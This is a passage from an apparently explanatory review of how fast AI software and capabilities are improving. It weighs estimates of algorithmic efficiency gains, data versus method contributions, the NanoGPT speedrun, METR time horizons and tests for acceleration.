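Work published since May 2026 mostly reuses these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the 6x estimate and describes efficiency as having improved exponentially, which the method behind that estimate assumes. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses 3x for pre-training and 3.5x for the whole training process. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *AI software progress*, has entries up to September 2026 but no new estimate of the rate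 after the February survey.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest calculation, pools four earlier estimates into a rate of 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli is mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. His main source implies that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls by 3.2x a year, and pooling this estimate with three based on training lowers the rate to 2.5x. In his simulations of whether AI research could accelerate itself, uncertainty about this rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

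### Laboratories choose their compute

The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result, because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after they have seen how well their methods work. In a simplified version with only the data term, the true relationship is

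ln L = ln B − b · ln D − u · (Y − Y₀) − b · ε

Here ε is how much better a laboratory's software is than the average for its year. The rate of progress is u/b. Researchers can't observe ε, so if it is related to the data D, the estimated effect of data includes part of the effect of ε.

The direction of the error depends on which laboratories have the better software. If those with the most data also have the best methods, perhaps because both take money and skilled staff, the fit overestimates the effect of data. The estimate of b is then too high, the estimate of u/b is too low, and real progress is faster than estimated. But a laboratory with excellent methods might lead with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival has to use more data to compensate. The fit would then underestimate the effect of data and overstate progress.

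Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. When better software tended to go with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, the estimate was 16.5% a year. When it tended to go with smaller datasets, at a correlation of −0.5, the estimate was 93%. These results depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, so the bias could be large, but the simulations don't establish its actual size.

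The note compares two estimates of b, about 0.37 from controlled experiments and about 0.04 from the 2024 study. If selection explains the whole gap, the study overstated the growth rate about nine times. A doubling time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and progress would be about 12% a year, much slower than Moore's law. Epoch AI's survey calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

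But the comparison doesn't justify a correction that large. The experiments estimated b with a separate constant E for the loss that no model can avoid, while the preferred version of the 2024 formula left E out, which alone makes b much smaller. With the constants from the Chinchilla replication, and ignoring model size, increasing the data from 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens lowers the total loss only from 2.02 to 1.91. A formula without E would need an exponent of about 0.025 to fit this decrease, even though the true exponent of the data term is 0.366 and no selection has taken place.

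Leaving out E should also shrink u by about the same proportion, because software in this model multiplies the data, so the ratio u/b would stay roughly the same. The 2024 study did find that including E made little difference to its doubling times. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two values of b could differ for many reasons. But his general objection still stands, and applies to almost every estimate that relies on published models.

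### Compute that the records leave out

These methods also depend on how much compute each model used, and the available numbers mostly cover pre-training, the main text-prediction stage. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. If newer models use more of it, they appear to reach a given score with less compute than they needed. A model recorded at 10²⁴ operations that used another 10²⁴ in post-training would look twice as efficient as it was.

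Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute used for the vast majority of the models he studied, with Grok 4 as an exception. The error from leaving it out will grow if companies keep shifting compute to that stage. Epoch AI's survey cites estimates of the gains from post-training of 5x to 30x for individual techniques and about 10x for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But nobody outside the companies has enough data to turn these gains into a yearly rate.

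Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Scher compared two models from Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. But it wrote much longer answers, which made it cost more to use, so part of the apparent saving in training only moved the cost to users.

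Distillation makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, and took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If researchers count only DistilBERT's own training, this is a gain of about 33x. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, and the two together used 103% of BERT's compute, so a developer starting from nothing would have saved no compute.

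If n students share one teacher, and each is charged an equal part of the teacher's training, the gain per student is

1 / (0.03 + 1/n)

The gain is 7.7x with 10 students and 25x with 100. The same applies to synthetic data when developers don't count the compute a larger model used to generate it.

Whether to count the teacher model depends on the purpose of the estimate. Scher keeps distilled models in his data because developers who want to catch up will use whatever models already exist. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to know what a frontier laboratory gets from its own compute. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x a year. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because companies often don't disclose it and some distilled models were probably in both versions. Ho and colleagues suspect that even OpenAI's o3,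 a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

### Better scores on particular tasks

A rate based on benchmarks can also rise because developers train for the benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, and companies tune new models for the kinds of tasks in current tests. The index Scher used includes many tasks that require a model to operate software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so an old model's low score partly reflects what its developers were aiming for. Epoch AI's survey treats this as a reason to lower estimates only slightly, because newer models also do better on work nobody specifically trained them to do.

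Software progress can also be fast for one ability and absent for another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 openly available models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall. If the trend found by Xiao and colleagues applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, small models improved a great deal on reasoning tests. A single rate of progress for AI software therefore depends on which abilities the researcher includes in the average.

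### Constant, slowing or jumping?

The 2024 study covers the longest period for language models, so it has the best chance of showing whether the rate of progress has changed. Its researchers allowed for one change in the rate, tried several possible years for it, and compared the doubling times before and after. Progress was faster after every cutoff year, but the difference was clear only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and described the test as "statistically under-powered". The test could also have missed a moderate slowdown. Even for the whole period, the 95% interval runs from 1.8x to 6.3x a year, and estimates from only part of the data are less precise.

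The data also aren't enough to tell what kind of improvement took place. The researchers tried versions of the scaling law in which better software changed the exponents over time, so that gains depended on a model's size. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the one with a constant yearly factor.

There is some direct evidence of jumps. The study estimated that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3.3 to 46). On a log scale, that is roughly a fifth of the progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. Averaging can hide such a jump in a steady trend, as it can with solvers.

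Newer data sets contain more capable models but cover much less time. Most of Scher's lines span less than a year, and over short periods chance differences between companies can be larger than the trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold difference were one month's progress, a year's progress at the same rate would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

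Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores for AI models had begun rising faster, and found that the scores rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024. But the same test detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and the scores reflect growth in compute as well as better software.

Comparing studies doesn't solve the problem either, because they measure progress differently. The estimate of about 3x a year for 2012 to 2023 is based on loss after pre-training. Scher's estimate of at least 16x a year for 2023 to 2025 is based on benchmark scores after post-training and includes distilled models. These differences could account for much of the apparent acceleration, even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

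## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

Experimenters can avoid many of the problems with published models by training new ones that differ in only one respect. To keep the cost down, they use small models and then have to extrapolate the results to larger scales.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this approach to look for the 22,000-fold compute saving that the 2024 study of published language models had estimated. They trained small language models on the same sample of web text, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

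### Small changes save little

Most of the components were tested on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion.

| Newer method | Older method | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers in the network before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters during training | SGD, a simpler procedure | 1.67x |
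| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | Older schedules | Less than 1.05x |

These savings don't multiply when the changes are combined. An early Transformer differs from a modern one in four of these respects, and multiplying the four separate savings predicts a gain of 3.55x. The measured gain was only 1.33x, or 2.7x when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest that putting one old part into a modern design does extra damage because the old part doesn't fit the rest. Studies that remove one component at a time and multiply the results will therefore exaggerate progress.

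Altogether, the modern Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute than an older LSTM network. Published estimates suggest another factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 from better datasets, and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even if all these gains multiply, the total is about 76x, which is 290 times too small.

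*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also reports a modest combined gain, of up to 3.5x, from methods that should help at any scale. Methods designed for large amounts of compute made its smallest models worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew.

### A gain that grows with compute

To see whether larger models benefit more, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design achieved with a given amount of compute C:

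LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Early Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponents of the two Transformers are almost equal, so the changes made since 2017 save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

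The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as training compute grows. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the early Transformer's shows how fast:

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The fitted curves give these values:

| Compute used to train the early Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
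|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 14x |
| 10¹⁸ | 62x |
| 10²⁰ | 280x |
| 10²² | 1,300x |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and training them took on the order of 10¹⁷ operations.

The different exponents are consistent with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory that scaling exponents come from the statistics of language, because a worse design could fail to make full use of those statistics.

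The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The older advice was nearly right at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but it becomes more wasteful as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain instead of training models. They got 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² operations, and their formula gives about 18x at 10²⁴. Both numbers apply only if developers had been following the older advice, and nobody knows how many were.

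### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

- Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained according to the older advice gives 352x.
- Rebalancing model size and data gives 3.7x.
- Everything else gives 2.6x, which is about what one gets by multiplying the measured 1.33x by the estimated 2x for mixture of experts.

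The product is about 3,360x, slightly less than the rounded factors give. On a log scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the rebalancing for 16%, and all the other changes together for 12%.

The 3,360x gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x from published models. Better data, better tokenizers or many small untested improvements could make up the difference. However, the totals are not quite comparable, and the yearly rates disagree by more than the totals suggest. A gain of 3,360x over 11 years is 2.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the older estimate at 2.8x a year, which would reach 22,000x in less than ten years and about 93,000x in 11.

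The total also depends heavily on the gap between the exponents, because the calculation extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the gap were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930x. The 3,360x figure is fairly close to the older estimate, but with this much uncertainty, the agreement is only weak evidence for either number. The finding that two steps account for most of the progress is more reliable, because it held in every version of the calculation.

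The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each design but acknowledge that better settings could give LSTMs a steeper curve. They also trained all models on passages of only 128 tokens.

One critic objected that the experiments covered only six innovations, while recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. One of these is Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting parameters, which may halve the compute needed. Gundlach replied that such methods came after the period under study. That answers the objection to the estimate for 2012 to 2023, but it also means the experiments can't show whether progress since then has been equally concentrated.

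### Exponential compared with what?

Suppose researchers had no new ideas, but developers kept raising training compute by 4.1x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. By the formula above, the Transformer's lead over an LSTM trained with the same compute would grow by about 60% a year (4.1^0.33 ≈ 1.6). A researcher who measured progress against the LSTM would report exponential progress in software, although the software had not changed.

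Measured growth in efficiency can depend on the baseline, which Gundlach and colleagues call reference dependence. Their example is a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as those.

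The claim that software progress is exponential is therefore incomplete unless one also specifies the older method and how compute changes over time. If much of the improvement comes from using more compute with existing methods, a formula based on the calendar year will still fit past data well, because compute has grown steadily. But it will fail as soon as the growth in compute changes.

The Transformer was still a real improvement in software. If the field had stayed with LSTMs, a developer in 2023 would have needed on the order of 1,000 times as much compute to do as well. But developers got this benefit gradually, as they used more compute.

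A developer whose computing budget stayed small gained much less from this progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress over about a decade comes to perhaps 20x, compared with 32x over ten years under Moore's law. At that scale, AI software improved more slowly than chips did, while at the largest scales it improved much faster. This dependence on scale also makes good methods harder to recognise, because one that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one, which matters for predictions about AI systems that improve themselves.

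### Better data or better methods

These experiments held the training text fixed, so they could not measure what better text contributes. Loss is also a poor measure of that contribution, because it depends on which text the model has to predict.

An AI researcher argued in August 2025 that forecasters were overlooking better data as the main cause of AI progress, and that it accounts for a large part of what they call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, for instance, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. The researcher attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

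The argument rested on experience in the field, and the researcher presented no measurements. Readers raised several points in reply:

- The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper explained all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000x without any help from data, which seems to leave little room for it. But both numbers are based on loss. Better data could raise test scores a great deal while hardly changing how well a model predicts ordinary text.
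- A co-author of that paper answered that the unexplained part needn't be data. In the co-author's view, many specific changes have produced many specific abilities, and it is hard to count them all in the same unit.
- For someone who wants to predict what AI companies will achieve, progress from data still counts as progress.

Comparing published models can't settle whether better methods or better data make a model more efficient. Another commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign of better methods. But Gopher's training data also contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result just as well.

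The August 2025 argument ended with a proposal to run old and new training recipes on old and new data with equal compute. In September 2026, two other researchers published a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, made up of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger crawl. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

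| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Saving in compute | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | About 15x | 1.57x |

Data contributed a factor of 12.0, about three times the 3.7 from methods. These gains don't multiply, as was also the case with the small changes to the Transformer. Their product is about 44, but the measured rate of 1.57x a year comes to only about 15x over six years.

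Data and methods therefore have no fixed shares of the total. If each separate gain was measured with the other input held at its 2019 level, a developer who already has the new data gains only a factor of 1.25 from the new recipe (15/12), while one who already has the new recipe gains a factor of 4 from the new data (15/3.7). Data contributes more in either order, but the gain from methods ranges from 1.25x to 3.7x, depending on which improvement comes first.

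The experimenters described the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They trained every recipe on every collection at one compute budget, and adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. This result covers only scores at that budget, with one training run per combination, so it doesn't show that the savings in compute multiply. When the savings from both were measured jointly, they did not multiply.

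They also gave reasons why the balance could differ for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, while a large model may be able to absorb mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a large budget would have to repeat many times. In addition, much research on methods has aimed to make large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and experiments with small models don't measure that benefit. Their choice of recipes and collections affected the results too. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal documents, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks hardly tested those subjects.

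Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence from larger models in DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 comparison of training datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. DCLM claims a tenfold efficiency gain for its own dataset, which would be close to the 12x in the smaller experiment. Most of the older web datasets, however, were within a factor of 3 of one another. This narrow range suggests that data, too, improved in a few large steps.

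Using data better can also look like having better data. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up essay, Gundlach discusses replications of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The smallest GPT-2 probably trained on about 100 billion tokens, and its replication reached the same score on a common-sense test with fewer than 10 billion. But the original had repeated a small collection of text about ten times, and its developers didn't yet know how much data a model of that size needed. Gundlach suspects that better text reduced the data needed by a factor of only 2 to 4, and that the rest of the reduction came from using text more sensibly.

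The experiments suggest that better methods contributed more than data over the whole period since 2012, because that period includes the Transformer's invention. Since 2019, data has probably contributed more, at least for small models and on multiple-choice tests. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the newer experiment doesn't cover the largest improvement in methods. In both sets of experiments, later changes to the Transformer's design saved little compute at small scale.

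However, the larger role of data since 2019 only weakly supports the argument that growing data causes the improvement. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so even the oldest collection was large enough. The newer collections helped because they contained better text. Their developers had more pages to choose from, but most of the collections were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl. Because the stock of web text is finite, further progress of this kind gets harder as the selection approaches the best text available.

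### A race to train the same model

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a much more detailed record of methods, because its rules hold nearly everything else fixed. *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the project's home page, describes a contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. The target comes from a May 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, which reached it in 45 minutes.

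The research organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, from 36 contributors, which had cut the time to 1.43 minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports 82 steps and a 33-fold speed-up by July. In October, Brunborg (2026) cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in a single step, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

If progress were exponential, the time would fall by about the same factor every month. The dated records show that it didn't:

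| Period | Time at start | Time at end | Average speed-up per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to early October 2024 | 45 min | 24.9 min | 1.15x |
| Early October to mid-November 2024 | 24.9 min | 5.03 min | 2.9x |
| Mid-November 2024 to late January 2025 | 5.03 min | 2.93 min | 1.27x |
| February to about mid-July 2025 | 3.00 min | 2.90 min | 1.01x |
| About mid-July 2025 to March 2026 | 2.90 min | 1.43 min | 1.09x |
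| March to October 2026 | 1.43 min | 0.11 min | 1.4x |

(The time for February 2025 is slightly longer than the one for January because the organisers changed how they measured it.)

The speedup averaged about 1.23x a month over the whole period, but only the winter of 2024–25 was close to that rate. Contributors made the training almost five times faster in six weeks in 2024, then hardly improved it for more than five months in 2025. Part of this variation must reflect how many people were working on it, because nobody kept the effort constant.

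The yearly rate also depends on when one starts counting. From May 2024 to March 2026, the record improved by almost 7x a year. But the first 20 records mostly applied techniques that researchers had already published, so they caught up on years of progress in a few months. Gundlach spreads the gains over the whole period since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets about 1.6x a year. His experiments imply 1.58x a year for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. He calls the match suspiciously close, since the two calculations differ by more than a factor of two for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover.

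Up to March 2026, most of the progress came from many modest steps. METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were and found that shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about 21x of the 31x. The three largest steps contributed about a third of the total on a log scale. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. New ideas also appeared. The Muon procedure came from the third record, and developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

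Brunborg's step is much larger than any of these. On a log scale, it accounts for about 30% of all the progress since May 2024. The method uses processors that had been mostly idle to build a table of which tokens follow which sequences in the training text. It then gives the model the most common continuations as hints, which makes quotations and stock phrases easy to predict. On some well-known passages, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2.

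That step makes data and methods harder to separate, because the table covers 37 billion tokens, far more text than the model itself trains on. It also shows the weakness of loss as a target, since looking up familiar phrases improves predictions without necessarily helping a model reason or write software.

Other speedrun methods may not carry over to large models either. When contributors applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training became about 2.5 times cheaper, whereas the small model's training time had fallen by a factor of more than 3. METR also notes that the records include only successes, so they don't show how many ideas failed.

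The speedrun and the retraining experiments both suggest that methods improve unevenly. For small models, many minor improvements add up, with busy periods, long pauses and an occasional large gain. At the scale of the leading models, most of the estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 comes from a single design change, but that estimate depends on extending curves far beyond the data.

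## Capability scores over time and the shape of the curve

Efficiency estimates hold capability fixed, while the capability claim is about how much the best systems have improved. Their improvement depends on compute as well as software, so even an exponential rise in capability wouldn't show that software had improved exponentially.

### Scores without a natural unit

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows the results on the MMLU exam, where random guessing gives 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The scores levelled off because the models already got nearly all the valid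 questions right, and this would have happened whether their progress was speeding up or slowing down.

The ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, gets around this ceiling because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues assume that a model with capability C scores

σ(a(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and a is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Nor does doubling them all and halving a. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero and the unit themselves.

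On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 46% higher. On the published ECI, the same models score 130 and 150, a difference of 15%. Neither percentage is meaningful because it depends on the scale used, and for the same reason the ECI's growth can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage a year.

The index can still show whether equal periods bring equal steps. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose along a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They also found a close relationship between their scores and time horizons:

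time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year. As with chess ratings, the same progress is linear when measured in these units and exponential when measured by time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

Time horizons are better suited to the question, because zero minutes really is zero and a two-hour task really is twice as long as a one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures them. METR pays skilled contractors to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes, which can be written as

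p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance at every two-hour task. Of the tasks rated at 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

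In March 2025, METR reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted those results much better than a straight line. Version 1.1 of the test (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
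|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

(The first row for version 1.1 still uses the original estimates for models from before 2023.)

Growth was faster in the later periods in both versions of METR's test, so the new tasks increased the acceleration but didn't create it. They lowered the estimates for two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

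*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, put the recent pace at about 10x a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total compute.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. That month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that horizons still double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

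### How precise the horizons are

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

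(METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Only the last row includes the correction.)

The intervals widen at the top because the test can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it contains tasks the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed its estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR now labels any result above 16 hours from version 1.1 as unreliable. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it.

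Even well below that limit, the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). The growth rate is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, which raises the line on a log scale without making it steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to its better programmers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

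A more basic problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) lets data from 228 tasks and 26 models determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to go from there to five-hour tasks.

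The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models at the end of 2024. Some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may therefore come from the measurement scale, even if the models improved at a constant pace. But the easy stretch can't explain why horizons have kept growing fast after passing well beyond 30 minutes.

The growth rate also depends on whether models may write out their reasoning before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them do so. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. That growth is still exponential, but slower than 3.6x or 10x a year.

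### Has progress sped up?

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting the next six months of results, then added one more model and repeated the test.

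They tried eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another option was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. They fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code.

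Progress since 2023 had clearly sped up on the first three measures. The time horizon was measured on a log scale, so a speedup there means the horizon itself grew faster than exponentially. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

A fit with two lines implies that the pace changed once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and has been steady since. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that progress keeps accelerating instead, because on each measure several upward-bending curves fit almost as well. Continued acceleration would lead to very different forecasts. Epoch AI's analysis is better evidence of a speed-up than Ho and colleagues' earlier test, which produced many false alarms, but it doesn't establish the new growth rate.

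WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training them for. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

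Newer ECI figures are roughly in line with the faster trend. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), cites a rule of thumb that the time horizon at 80% success doubles with every five points. By that rule, it would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated a larger speed-up inside Anthropic, to about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3x to 3x.

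### An index of benchmark records

Language models are recent, so all of these trends are short. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) presents an index that starts in 2009 and works somewhat like a stock market index. It covers 8,858 task-dataset pairs and rises when a system sets a new record or researchers introduce a new benchmark. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Over the long run, computing power doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten.

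Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap between computing and research output with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

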